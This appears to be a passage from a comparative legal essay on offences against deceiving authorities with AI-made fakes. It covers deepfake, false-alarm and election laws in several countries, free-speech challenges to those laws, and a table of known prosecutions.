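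Forgery is easier to prove than Pennsylvania's offence because an intention to deceive is enough. Forgery could also cover a fake evacuation notice on city letterhead that contains no face or voice. It would not cover a fake photograph of the flood described in the notice, because the photograph is not a written instrument.

### Italy, France and a Hungarian bill

Italy's 2025 law on AI (*Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132*, Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025) added Article 612-quater to the Criminal Code. The article sets a prison term of one to five years for anyone who causes "unjust harm" to a person by spreading, without that person's consent, AI-falsified images, video or voices that could pass as genuine. Fragasso (2025) discusses it together with the law's general aggravating circumstance for AI, which, unlike the new offence, can apply to fakes of events such as a flood.

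Unlike the American laws, Article 612-quater requires that the conduct cause harm. Italian prosecutors also normally need a complaint from the victim, unless the victim is a public authority targeted because of its official role. This exception would often cover a mayor.

France's offence is older and has fewer requirements. Article 226-8 of its Criminal Code already covered doctored recordings, and a law of May 2024 extended it to AI-generated content. A person commits the offence by showing the public or any third party a fake of someone's image or words without that person's consent, unless the fake is obvious or expressly disclosed. Prosecutors do not have to prove harm or an intention to cause it. The maximum penalty is one year in prison and a €15,000 fine, or two years and €45,000 if the fake is shared through a public online service. Sexual deepfakes fall under a separate offence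 with heavier penalties.

Előd Novák, a Hungarian opposition politician, cited the French law in a bill to Hungary's parliament, the Országgyűlés (2025). Hungary already punishes false recordings made to damage someone's reputation. The bill would no longer require that purpose and would cover anyone who, without consent, makes available a deceptively realistic AI recording that resembles a real person. The maximum sentence would be one year in prison, or three if the recording reached a large audience, the victim was under 18, or the aim was to influence an election.

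According to the explanatory notes to Hungary's bill, sharing a fake in a closed chat of a few friends would not count as making it available. Under French law, one recipient is enough. There appears to be no public report that Hungary's parliament passed the bill.

South Korea seems to have no general offence of this kind, so prosecutors must show some further wrong. In September 2026 a Seoul court fined a district-office worker 6 million won for posting AI pictures that showed him and a colleague as a couple. Park (2026), in *District Official in His 50s Fined over AI Images of a Colleague*, reports that 5 million won was for a sexual-deepfake offence and 1 million for defamation. The worker argued that the pictures were not sexual, and the judge had to reject that argument to convict him of the sexual-deepfake offence.

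### Election deepfakes

Some election laws punish realistic fakes without requiring a stolen likeness or a false alarm. Since January 2024, South Korea has banned the use of AI-made images, audio and video for campaign purposes in the 90 days before a vote if they are hard to tell from reality. The maximum penalty is seven years in prison, or a fine of 10 to 50 million won.

In the last 90 days of a campaign, this rule bans such material even if it is true, labelled and made with the consent of the person shown. Before then, campaigners may use it if they label it. In the 2022 presidential race, Yoon Suk Yeol's campaign used an openly artificial "AI Yoon" to answer voters' questions. The same avatar would probably be illegal in the last 90 days of a campaign today.

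The Ulsan District Court convicted a man in his fifties under a related rule about false statements and fined him 2 million won. The man, who planned to run for office, had made and distributed a deepfake video that showed him on the cover of *Time* magazine. According to Lee Bo-ram, the conviction, reported on December 3, 2026, was the first reported case under a new provision that increases the penalty for election falsehoods spread with deepfakes. The OECD's *First Legal Action in South Korea Against Deepfake Election Misinformation* dates the first such complaint to the run-up to the local elections of June 3.

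The would-be candidate used his own face in the video. Pennsylvania's law would not cover it because he consented, and Washington's would not because it requires a likeness of "another". The Korean offence instead depends on a false fact and the purpose of winning. Its basic version, Article 250 of the election law, does not require the use of AI. In July 2026 a Seoul court convicted Yoon under Article 250 for false statements in the 2022 race and sentenced him to 18 months, suspended for three years (NewsTomato's *Yoon Suk Yeol Sentenced to 18 Months over Election Law* (2026)).

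The fine in Ulsan was small, but it may prevent the man from pursuing his political plans. A fine of 1 million won or more for an election offence generally bars a person from standing for office for five years once the judgment is final.

Taiwanese prosecutors instead applied the offence of aggravated defamation to a man in his sixties who put a Taipei mayoral candidate into a fake Facebook photograph with a naked woman and drugs. They deferred prosecution for two years on condition that he attend ten classes on the law, according to Seoul Shinmun's *"A Mayoral Candidate with a Naked Woman and Drugs?"* (2026). Defamation law protects the candidate's reputation, so it would not have covered the flattering fake in Ulsan.

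In the United States, more than half the states regulate AI in elections, ABC News reports. Many of these laws require only disclosure, and some carry criminal penalties. New York's 2024 law requires disclosure and lets a candidate ask a court to block a deepfake. Laws in California and Minnesota have faced constitutional challenges. In July 2026, two Democrats reintroduced a federal bill to ban deceptive AI campaign advertising (IANS, *US lawmakers move to ban deceptive AI ads*, 2026).

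Creatori di Futuro's *Deepfake al voto, l'Italia ha un'opportunità di leadership europea* objects to relying on Italy's new deepfake offence during campaigns because courts can rarely settle a criminal case before polling day. Italy has also raised the penalty for interfering with someone's political rights by deception to two to six years in prison if the deception involves AI.

### The acquittal of Steve Kramer

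The best-known American trial over a copied voice ended in an acquittal. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a recorded call in a voice like President Joe Biden's, urging them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted arranging the call and said he wanted to warn people about AI.

Prosecutors charged him with eleven felonies, for trying to deceive people into not voting, and eleven misdemeanours, for falsely representing himself as a candidate. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of all 22 charges. The defence had argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll, because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned it. It also argued that the call never gave Biden's name, and that Biden was not a declared candidate in that primary. (His supporters had organised a write-in campaign.)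 Juries do not explain their verdicts, so it is unclear which argument mattered.

Nobody seriously disputed that the call imitated Biden's voice. But the impersonation charge depended on whether Biden was legally a candidate, which the defence could contest even though it had little to do with the deception. Washington State's forged-likeness law would have avoided that problem, though prosecutors there would still have had to prove an unlawful purpose. Kramer was acquitted, but the Federal Communications Commission had separately fined him $6 million.

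### The mayor's evacuation order

If the maker publicly posts the video of the mayor without a label, and it looks real, the likely results under these laws are as follows.

| Law | Likely result for the mayor video |
|---|---|
| US federal law, section 912 | Not guilty, because a mayor is not a federal official |
| New Jersey, deepfake crime | Guilty if the maker's purpose was to raise a false alarm |
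| Pennsylvania, digital forgery | Unclear, because wanting people to leave home may not be an intention to injure |
| Washington, forged digital likeness | Guilty if the maker posted it as genuine for an unlawful purpose |
| New York, forgery | Doubtful without a written notice |
| Italy, Article 612-quater | Guilty if it unjustly harmed the mayor or another person |
| France, Article 226-8 | Guilty |
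| South Korea, 90-day rule | Guilty only if the maker was campaigning |

American states also have offences of posing as a public servant. In Texas and New York, the accused must generally have intended someone to submit to the false authority or rely on it. A fake video of a mayor ordering an evacuation would clearly meet that requirement if its maker hoped people would obey. The defence could still argue that posting a video of the mayor is different from claiming to be the mayor, though that argument would be weaker if the video came from an account in the mayor's name.

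In France the maker's best defence would be that the fake was obvious. It would not matter that everyone stayed at home, or that the maker sent it only to a cousin. If the maker removed the mayor and posted only the flooded tunnel, Article 226-8 would not apply, and prosecutors would have to rely on the law on fake disasters. The forged-likeness laws in the three American states would not apply either. Article 226-8 and the state laws could apply if the video showed a recognisable driver in the trapped car, provided that the driver was a real person and, in America, that the maker had one of the required purposes.

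## Free-speech limits: vagueness, overbreadth and chilling effects

Laws against deceiving the authorities punish people for what they say or show, so defendants can argue that the law itself violates their right to free expression. A law is vague if people cannot tell from its wording what it forbids. It is overbroad if it forbids much protected speech along with the speech it may punish. Either defect can have a chilling effect, where people withhold lawful speech for fear of prosecution. Courts have mostly accepted laws against false emergency reports but have been much more sceptical of laws against public falsehoods in general.

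### Why American law protects some lies

In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a new member of a California water board, falsely told a public meeting that he had received the Medal of Honor. The Stolen Valor Act made it a crime to lie about a military decoration, regardless of the liar's motive or whether the lie hurt anyone. The Supreme Court struck the Act down in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012).

Six of the nine justices agreed on that result, but only four joined the main opinion, by Justice Anthony Kennedy, according to U.S. Courts' *Holding*. The First Amendment's few traditional exceptions, such as fraud and true threats, do not include "any general exception for false statements", according to the official summary of the decision. Earlier rulings against liars had involved fraud, defamation or some other legal harm in addition to the falsehood. Kennedy feared that if the government could punish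 this lie, it could make lying a crime on an endless list of subjects.

Dissenting in *United States v. Alvarez*, Justice Samuel Alito pointed out that Alvarez's own lawyer could not name any truthful speech that the Stolen Valor Act might chill. The Court struck the Act down anyway, so a law can violate the First Amendment even if it chills no truthful speech. Congress passed a narrower version in 2013. According to Hudson's *United States v. Alvarez (2012)*, it applies only to people who lie about their service to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit.

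### False alarms after Alvarez

The ruling did not strike down laws against false reports. Kennedy distinguished 18 USC 1001, the federal ban on lying to officials, because it covers statements to the government about official business. Justice Stephen Breyer, whose separate opinion supplied the other two votes, observed that laws against lies about crimes and catastrophes usually require serious public harm to be foreseeable, or cover lies very likely to cause it. A newspaper can expose a false claim of war heroism a week later, but a correction that late would not help a dispatcher who has to decide right away whether to send an ambulance.

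One of Breyer's examples was a Federal Communications Commission rule on broadcast hoaxes. A station breaks the rule only if it knows that a report of a crime or catastrophe is false, can foresee substantial public harm, and causes such harm. Diverting police or rescuers from their duties counts as substantial public harm. The rule does not apply to people who post on social media, but it is a good model of a hoax law that would survive a First Amendment challenge.

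Courts have also upheld laws that require less. In *United States v. Keyser* (2012), a federal appeals court upheld the federal hoax offence, 18 USC 1038, in the case of a man who had posted packets of sugar labelled as anthrax to publicise his novel. The court reasoned that a false terrorist threat is more than a simple lie because it frightens people and makes the emergency services respond.

A student in Albany, New York, falsely claimed to the police and on Twitter that she was the victim of a racist attack on a bus. In *People v. Burwell* (2020), a state appeals court threw out the part of her conviction that rested on the tweets. It held that an angry argument on Twitter was not the kind of public alarm that can justify punishing speech, and that other users could answer her there. The same statute still covers lies told to a 911 dispatcher.

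Someone who posts a fake picture of a flooded tunnel could cite *Burwell*, but a prosecutor could reasonably answer that drivers might turn around and a fire crew might set out before anyone had established that the tunnel was dry. The prosecutor's argument would be weaker if the post was an hour old and the top comment already said the picture was fake.

### Rulings on election deepfakes

No American court appears to have ruled on whether a false-alarm law is constitutional when applied to an AI-made picture. The closest rulings concern election deepfakes, and Christopher Kohls, a political commentator, brought two of the main cases. In July 2024 he posted a video, labelled as parody, in which an AI-generated imitation of Vice President Kamala Harris's voice ridiculed her candidacy.

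California's AB 2839 let almost anyone who received "materially deceptive" election content sue over it. The law covered fakes that were reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances of winning, and some fakes of election officials and voting equipment. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck it down in its *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025).

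The judge accepted that California had a compelling interest in honest elections. But the law treated speech differently depending on its subject, viewpoint and speaker. For example, it banned fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that flattered the same candidate. The state therefore had to show that it had used the least restrictive means available, and the judge found that it had not tried alternatives such as fact-checking or a narrower law. AB 2839 also required only that harm was reasonably likely, whereas fraud requires that someone relied on the lie and was harmed by it.

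The law was also too vague. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might repel some voters and attract others, so nobody could know in advance whether it would harm the candidate. The state's own lawyer took no position on whether the Harris video was illegal. The law allowed satire if it carried a prominent disclaimer, but the judge held that forcing comedians to include one "would kill the joke".

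A companion law, AB 2655, required large platforms to deal with such content. The same court blocked it for a different reason, ruling in its *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) that it conflicted with Section 230, the liability shield for online platforms. California has asked a federal appeals court to revive AB 2655, and X Corp., owner of the social network X, is opposing the appeal, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*.

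Minnesota's law makes it a crime to share a realistic deepfake shortly before an election without the consent of the person shown and with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The person sharing it must know, or reasonably should know, that it is a deepfake. Kohls challenged the law together with Mary Franson, a state legislator. Franson had shared the Harris video from a post by Elon Musk that did not mention parody.

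In February 2026 a federal appeals court refused to temporarily block Minnesota's election deepfake law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) quotes the court's reasons at length. The court found that Kohls lacked standing (a sufficient personal stake to sue) because a video labelled as parody is not a deepfake under the statute. Franson had standing because her unlabelled repost was arguably illegal, but she had waited sixteen months to sue over a law she had voted for. The court did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment.

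The court later refused to rehear the case, which is now on hold for possible coordination with a challenge by X Corp., according to a page by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (*Kohls v. Ellison*, 2024). The judge in X's case dismissed one of the company's constitutional claims and put its First Amendment claim on hold, FindLaw reports. X then amended its challenge, and Minnesota has asked the judge to dismiss it, arguing that X faces no credible threat of prosecution (Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*).

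Hawaii and Montana have also lost in court. In January 2026 a federal judge struck down Hawaii's ban on deceptive election media, according to The Washington Times (2026). In September another federal judge ruled for a political committee accused of breaking Montana's law, as Hansen reported in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*. Montana's regulator had already accepted that the committee's AI-made mailers were satire, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026).

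| Law | Main ruling | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | Unconstitutional | Injunction protects the named plaintiffs |
| California AB 2655 | Conflicts with Section 230 | State has appealed; no known decision |
| Minnesota § 609.771 | No decision on free speech | In force; two challenges pending |
| Hawaii Act 191 | Unconstitutional | No later decision known |
| Montana's election deepfake law | Violates the First Amendment | No later decision known |

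These rulings pose only a limited threat to hoax laws. Whether a tunnel has flooded is a matter of fact, unlike whether a video will cost a candidate votes. False-alarm laws don't favour one political viewpoint, and private citizens cannot use them to sue comedians. The California judge suggested limiting AB 2839 to lies that cause legally recognised harm, or to lies about demonstrable facts such as the date of an election.

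But the judge's criticism of speculative harm could apply to offences that depend on a post's likely effect, such as Texas § 42.06 and the part of New York's law on public warnings. The risk to a prosecution is greatest when it concerns a public post that no official acted on. These cases pose little risk to a prosecution over a direct call to 911.

### South Korea's ban on false communications

South Korea's Constitutional Court dealt with a similar problem in 2010. Park Dae-sung, who wrote about the economy online as "Minerva", had posted in December 2008 that the government had ordered financial institutions to stop buying dollars. Prosecutors charged him under Article 47(1) of the Framework Act on Telecommunications, which carried up to five years in prison for false communications made "for the purpose of harming the public interest". He spent about 100 days in custody before a Seoul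 court acquitted him in April 2009. The Seoul court found that he had neither known his posts were false nor intended to harm the public interest.

Park then challenged the law itself. The Constitutional Court heard his case together with the case of someone accused of falsely claiming that riot police had raped a protester. In December 2010 it struck down Article 47(1) by seven votes to two. The majority held that "public interest" was too vague for a criminal law, because people disagree about what the public interest is and the same statement can serve one part of it and harm another. The dissenters thought that judges could give the phrase a workable meaning, and that false information spreads online too quickly to go unpunished.

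Article 47(2), which survived, carries up to three years in prison or a fine of 30 million won for false public communications made for one's own or someone else's gain, or to harm another person. After *Alvarez*, Congress similarly limited the Stolen Valor Act to people seeking a benefit. Gain is easier to define than the public interest, and prosecutors can prove it with bank records, but it has little to do with how much trouble a fake causes. The man who posted a picture of the escaped wolf in Daejeon "for fun" would probably fall outside Article 47(2), even though the picture caused search teams to move.

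In July 2026, Busan police referred a YouTuber to prosecutors over AI-made videos of Chinese officers attacking protesters. His case is a clearer fit because, according to Seoul Shinmun, he earned money from repeated false posts. The 2010 case involved a similar false story about riot police, but prosecutors now have to show only that he wanted money, and can ignore the public interest. He could argue that the money came from advertising and that genuine videos would have earned it too. There appears to be no public report of a verdict.

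Police arrested another YouTuber over fake police bodycam videos with more than 30 million views, according to the OECD's *YouTuber Arrested for Spreading AI-Generated Fake Police Bodycam Videos and Pornography*, a machine-written summary. He is also accused of selling AI-generated pornography and taking part in investment fraud. The summary does not name the charge for the bodycam videos. Article 47(2) would fit the videos if he profited from the views. Obstruction by deception would be harder to prove, because the videos misled viewers and nothing in the summary suggests that an officer acted on them.

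In December 2025 South Korea's National Assembly passed a law against "false or fabricated information". JURIST's *South Korea assembly passes controversial ‘fake news’ bill amid free press fears* reports that 170 of the 177 members present voted for it, after a filibuster by the conservative opposition. Courts can award damages of up to five times the proven loss. The media regulator can also fine outlets that repeatedly spread information a court has found to be false.

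Journalists' groups and civil liberties advocates objected that the bill's wording was vague and gave the press too little protection, and they urged President Lee Jae-myung to veto it. Song Ji-won, a lawyer, warned that one untrue sentence might get a whole video taken down. The ruling Democratic Party replied that disinformation threatens democracy and that the state must regulate falsehoods people spread to cause harm or make a profit. The threat of high damages could make a newspaper drop an accurate story it cannot fully prove. The law is less relevant to a prankster who sends a fake to the fire service, because its main penalties are not criminal.

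### Proportionality under the European Convention

The European Convention on Human Rights allows more restrictions on speech than the First Amendment does, but Article 10 requires governments to justify them. A restriction must have a basis in law that is clear enough for people to foresee the consequences of what they say. It must pursue an aim listed in Article 10, such as public safety or preventing disorder. It must also be "necessary in a democratic society", meaning that it must meet a pressing social need and be proportionate to its aim.

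In *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights applied this test to a forged document. During the 1999 presidential election, a lawyer in Donetsk had handed out eight copies of a fake newspaper announcing that President Leonid Kuchma was dead. A Ukrainian court gave him a suspended five-year prison sentence. The European Court ruled that his conviction violated Article 10 because he had not made the forgery, had doubts about whether it was true, and had reached few people. It added that Article 10 protects discussion of information even if people strongly suspect that it is false.

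The ruling does not protect someone who phones an ambulance service with an invented story, because public safety is a listed aim, the need to restrict such calls is obvious, and a modest penalty is hardly disproportionate. The ruling would help someone who forwarded the AI-made video of a French coup to a few friends and asked whether it was real.

Italy's Article 658 is more open to a proportionality challenge under Article 10 because it covers careless people as well as liars. Fining someone who causes an evacuation by recklessly repeating a rumour might be proportionate, but jailing a frightened resident who believed a convincing AI picture of a flood would be hard to justify. England's section 179 requires intended harm, which makes a conviction easier to defend under Article 10 but leaves many hoaxes on the authorities outside the offence.

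The European Court of Human Rights gives satire extra protection. In *Eon v. France* (2013), it ruled against France over a suspended €30 fine for a man who had waved a placard repeating a rude remark by President Nicolas Sarkozy. It reasoned that even a small criminal penalty could discourage satire on matters of public interest. But humour is not a complete defence. In *Z.B. v. France* (2021), the court upheld the conviction of a man who gave his three-year-old nephew a T-shirt reading "I am a bomb", which the boy wore to nursery school.

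### Singapore, China and India

Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019 (POFMA) lets any minister order a person to publish a correction, and people can challenge the order in court only afterwards. The Act also makes it a crime to communicate a false statement of fact if the person knows or has reason to believe that it is false and communicating it is likely to damage one of several public interests, including public safety and confidence in the government.

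Human Rights Watch and the International Commission of Jurists have argued that these interests are too broad and that ministers will use the law against critics. The government replies that POFMA covers facts, not opinion, satire or parody, that a correction normally appears beside the original post instead of replacing it, and that judges make the final decision. Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld the correction power in 2021.

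The first reported criminal prosecution under POFMA began in March 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *Indian Charged In Singapore For Defaming Minister, Promoting Racial Ill Will* (2026). The accused, a 59-year-old man, allegedly said in videos he posted on TikTok that the government groomed only ethnic Chinese people as leaders, that it could trace votes to punish voters, and that no low- or middle-income people who had used their pension savings for housing had reached the official retirement sums. Singapore Police Force's *Man To Be Charged With Offences Under The Penal Code* (2026) says that he had received conditional warnings over two of the videos in 2024. He also faces charges of defamation and attempting to promote racial ill will. No verdict appears to have been publicly reported.

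None of the reported charges mentions AI or a misled official. All three statements concern how the government treats citizens, so the case supports the critics' fear more than it shows a need to protect emergency services. POFMA has attracted most of the criticism, but section 14D, the false-message offence used in the crocodile case, is broader in one respect because prosecutors do not have to show that the falsehood was likely to harm any public interest. Someone who sends a harmless private hoax therefore faces a greater risk of prosecution under section 14D than under POFMA.

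The Wuhan doctors are the best-known example of police punishing a warning that was largely correct. On December 30, 2019, Li Wenliang told former classmates in a private chat that seven patients had SARS. Two days later Wuhan police announced that they had dealt with eight people for spreading rumours, and on January 3 they made Li sign a reprimand. The disease was Covid-19, caused by a virus related to the SARS virus. In an article later that month, China's Supreme People's Court observed that people might have protected themselves earlier if they had believed the "rumour". Li died of Covid-19 in February, and in March the Wuhan police withdrew the reprimand and apologised.

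His message was accurate on what mattered, despite one false detail. A law that requires knowledge of falsity would have protected him if police and courts had applied it honestly. His case also shows the danger of letting an authority judge statements about its own performance during an emergency, when it may know little more than the person it accuses.

Police in the Indian state of Haryana arrested two people in September 2026 over an AI-made image of a violent scene involving a police officer. The image circulated on social media as if it showed a real incident, according to NDTV's *Haryana Police Arrest 2 For Creating Violent AI Image Of Cop* (2026), which does not name the charges or describe any effect on police work. Such an image could defame an officer or provoke a riot, but it could also be a crude protest against police brutality, so its caption and the two people's intent matter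 a great deal.

In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), India's Supreme Court struck down the broad offence in section 66A of the Information Technology Act, which covered, among other things, persistently sending messages known to be false in order to cause "annoyance" or "inconvenience". The court found such words too vague, since what annoys one person may not annoy another. England's old false-message offence used almost the same words.

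### Should a crime require disruption?

Requiring an actual disruption makes a law narrower and clearer. People who post an absurd or unconvincing picture commit no offence if nobody reacts, and prosecutors cannot rely on guesses about what might have happened. The requirement also ties the offence to a concrete harm, as the judges in *Alvarez* and the California case wanted.

The lack of any disruption helped Waylon Bailey in *Bailey v. Iles* (2023). Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, he joked on Facebook that sheriff's deputies in his Louisiana parish had orders to shoot "the infected", and added a hashtag calling for Brad Pitt, the star of a zombie film. Deputies arrested him for terrorising the public. A federal appeals court held that the post was protected speech and that the deputies had no good reason to arrest him, noting among other things that no member of the public had expressed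 concern. A jury later awarded him $205,000.

The drawback is that the accused does not control how officials respond. Two people can post the same fake picture of a flooded tunnel, and only the one whose city fails to check a traffic camera becomes a criminal. In Daejeon the city itself spread the wolf picture, so punishing the maker for everything that followed would also hold him responsible for the city's mistake.

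An authority's own response can also create the disruption it complains about. In 2016, Anthony Novak set up a Facebook page that parodied the police department of Parma, Ohio, and advertised, among other things, a "pedophile reform event". The page was online for roughly 12 hours, and about a dozen people called the police about it. Officers investigated, warned the public and arrested him under a state law against using a computer to disrupt police work. He spent four days in jail, and a jury later acquitted him.

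In *Novak v. City of Parma* (2022), a federal appeals court would not let Novak sue the officers over his parody of the police department's page, because they could reasonably have believed that he had broken the law. He had deleted comments calling the parody a fake and had copied the department's warning about it onto his own page. The case shows that when a law mainly requires disruption, a parody that prompts a dozen phone calls can lead to a felony charge.

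A disruption requirement works better when the offence also has a mental element tied to the disruption. Prosecutors would have to prove that officials responded and that the accused at least realised they probably would. The response should also be one that a competent official might make with the time and information available. South Korea's courts already apply a similar test to investigators who accept false evidence without checking it. Some malicious hoaxers would escape conviction because the dispatcher did not believe them, but a lesser offence or a charge of attempt could cover them.

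### Jokes, mistakes and reposts

Satire loses the protection of a parody label when someone reposts it without the label. Kohls's video was legal in Minnesota because he had marked it as parody, but Franson's unlabelled repost was arguably a crime. Courts can sensibly treat a label as strong evidence that the video's maker did not mean to deceive. Compulsory labels are harder to justify, at least in the United States, where the California judge thought the required disclaimer ruined the work. The EU tries to avoid that result by imposing a lighter duty on evidently satirical deepfakes.

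Most false-report laws cover people who repost a fake only if they know it is false, not if they believe it or merely suspect it. If someone posts a clearly labelled fake picture of a flooded tunnel as a joke, and a neighbour who believes it sends the police a copy with the label cropped out, neither may be guilty, even if a fire crew spends the night at the dry tunnel. Minnesota's "reasonably should know" standard would narrow this gap, but it would also require ordinary users to detect fakes that even professionals cannot always identify, such as the Singapore crocodile.

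Minnesota defended its deepfake law with a statement from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception. The statement cited an article that did not exist, because Hancock had used ChatGPT and failed to check the references. The judge excluded the statement, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. Hancock had put false information before a court, but when a witness does this carelessly and without knowing the information is false, the court should reject the evidence and the witness should not be prosecuted.

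Police mistakes are a more serious danger. In 2008 an 18-year-old woman in Lynnwood, Washington, reported that a stranger had raped her. Detectives doubted her, pressed her until she withdrew the report, and had her charged with making a false one. Investigators later found photographs of the attack on a serial rapist's hard drive. Such errors could become more common if officers begin to dismiss genuine photographs as AI-generated. A defendant should not have to prove that a picture is real, and an inconclusive detector result should not be enough to charge anyone.

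### Evidence of chilling effects

Courts often assume that people will censor themselves, but the appeals court in Kohls's Minnesota case asked for evidence. Kohls argued that the law would discourage others from sharing his videos and so reduce his income. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, users had reposted the Harris video more than 240,000 times, and Kohls had no evidence that anyone had held back. That figure doesn't rule out a chilling effect, because we can't tell from it how many reposts there would have been without the law.

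Researchers have measured chilling effects in other settings. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney examined monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects over 32 months. Views fell by about 20% after Edward Snowden's revelations of mass surveillance in June 2013. Reading these articles was legal, so the fall looks like a chilling effect, although changes in the news could explain part of it.

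In an experiment reported in *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff showed 255 people an invented Facebook post about American air strikes. Some first saw a reminder that the government might monitor their online activity. Among people who thought surveillance was justified, the reminder made those who believed they held a minority view less willing to speak. The study measured what people said they would do, and it concerned political opinions rather than false reports.

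Penney's *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (2017) came closer to criminal law. Penney surveyed more than 1,200 American adults on how they would react to several situations, including government surveillance, a personal legal notice about something they had posted, and a new law against cyberbullying. Surveillance and personal notices had the strongest chilling effects. The cyberbullying law seemed to make some women more willing to share things online, presumably because they expected less abuse. A law against hoaxes could conceivably have a similar benefit if people came to trust emergency warnings more, but the survey did not test this.

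*How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent* (Jennifer Pan and Alexandra Siegel, 2020) examined the effects of arrests using more than 300 million tweets and Google search data. Imprisoned Saudi critics posted less dissent after their release, but their followers kept posting and some became more critical. Saudi Arabia punishes dissent far more harshly than any democracy punishes hoaxes, so the size of the effect would probably be different in a democracy.

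None of these studies applies to the offences against deceiving the authorities. A fall in fake disaster pictures after an arrest could mean that the law had deterred hoaxes, which is its purpose. To find a chilling effect, researchers would have to look separately at lawful behaviour, such as posting labelled AI satire or sending the police a genuine photograph that looks implausible. No published study appears to do this.

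## What the enforcement record shows

Few cases of deceiving the authorities with synthetic media are known to have reached a verdict, and even fewer have led to jail. Official statistics cover much broader offences and rarely separate AI-made fakes from other lies. Most of the people police have caught used an ordinary app, left traces on their own phones or accounts, and confessed when questioned.

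### Known cases

The table below lists thirteen cases. In a few, such as the Jeju robbery, the fake deceived members of the public rather than an authority. It is unclear whether the hotel fire picture was AI-made. According to the OECD's *AI-Generated Crocodile Image Causes Public Disruption and Fine in An Giang* (2026), a woman in Vietnam used an AI-made picture to report a crocodile in a local canal, and officials went to deal with it. She was fined 7.5 million dong, a little under US$300.

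| Place and fake | Main charge | Latest known stage | Penalty | Time from act to that stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, crocodile | False message | Sentenced | 5 weeks in jail | 3½ months |
| Singapore, hotel fire | False message | Guilty plea | Not known | Almost 9 months |
| Daejeon, escaped wolf | Obstruction by deception | Arrest | None known | 15 days |
| Daegu, fabricated chats | Perjury, obstruction by deception | Indicted in detention | None known | Not known |
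| Jeju, police card | Robbery | Sentenced | 2 years in prison, suspended | 3½ months |
| Ulsan, magazine cover | Election falsehood | Convicted | Fine of 2 million won | Not known |
| St. Petersburg, Florida, attacker | False report | No-contest plea | Not known | About 2 months |
| Lake Mary, Florida, patrol car | False information, fabricating evidence | Charged | None known | 15 days to arrest |
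| Cicero, New York, ice damage | Falsely reporting an incident | Charged | None known | 3 days to arrest |
| North Bethesda, Maryland, intruder | False statements | Deal to drop charges | $1,000 payment | 10½ months |
| New Hampshire, Biden's voice | Deceiving voters, posing as a candidate | Acquitted | None from the court | Almost 17 months |
| Gansu, train crash | Picking quarrels | Criminal detention | None known | About 10 days after police found it |
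| An Giang, Vietnam, crocodile | Spreading AI-made misinformation | Fined | 7.5 million dong | Not known |

Only the man in the Singapore crocodile case is known to have received an unsuspended jail sentence. Five of the thirteen cases have no known outcome beyond an arrest, charge or indictment. The times do not fairly measure how fast each country's courts work, because a guilty plea is much quicker than a contested trial and some cases are still open.

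These cases are an unrepresentative sample because they include only fakes that somebody detected and a journalist or official then publicised. Police often announce an arrest, but prosecutors have less reason to announce that they have dropped a charge. The North Bethesda deal became public partly because the arrest had already attracted so much attention.

Cases without a suspect are even easier to miss. The OECD summary of the fake murder suspect case in Tongyeong describes a disrupted investigation but no arrest. Nobody is known to have been charged over the fake image of a wrecked bridge in Lancaster either. A table of arrests omits such cases, so it makes enforcement look more successful than it is.

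### What official figures count

British courts recorded 14 convictions for section 179's false-communications offence in 2024, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Malicious Communications Act 1988* (2025). There were 294 convictions for the companion offence of sending threatening messages. The 14 convictions cover any message that the sender knew was false and meant to cause harm, whether it concerned a public emergency or a private individual. They exclude convictions for wasting police time.

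Another set of British figures is hard to reconcile with these. The Free Speech Union, a campaign group, cites prosecution data that The Telegraph obtained under freedom of information law. The data show 292 people charged under the Online Safety Act's communications offences and 67 convicted. The charges include 23 prosecutions for false communications. Yet the minister's answer gives 308 convictions in 2024 for just two of the offences. The prosecution data must cover a shorter period or leave out some cases.

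Arrest figures are even harder to interpret. Dorset Police counts each person arrested but applies the offence category to the whole incident, so someone arrested for assault could appear under section 179 if the same incident involved a false message. The Ministry of Justice's public data has a separate code for the false-communications offence, as another minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Crime* (2025), but the code does not show what technology was used.

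China's numbers are much larger. In April 2024 the Ministry of Public Security announced that, since the previous December, police had caught more than 1,500 criminal suspects and given administrative penalties to more than 10,700 people in a campaign against online rumours. These figures cover rumours of every kind, and a criminal suspect has not necessarily been convicted. There were about seven administrative penalties for every criminal suspect. In the ten AI cases that the ministry published in November 2026, the ratio was only seven to three, perhaps because the ministry chose unusually serious cases.

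South Korea has figures for AI fakes, but they concern elections. The National Election Commission took legal action against three people over AI-made videos and images in the 2025 presidential race, according to the OECD's *Korean Election Commission Takes Legal Action Over Deepfake Election Ads*. The commission counted about 10,500 deepfake violations in that race, up from 388 before the 2024 parliamentary election, and dealt with most of them by asking platforms to remove the posts. The number of violations can't be compared directly with the number of people, because three people could be responsible for many posts.

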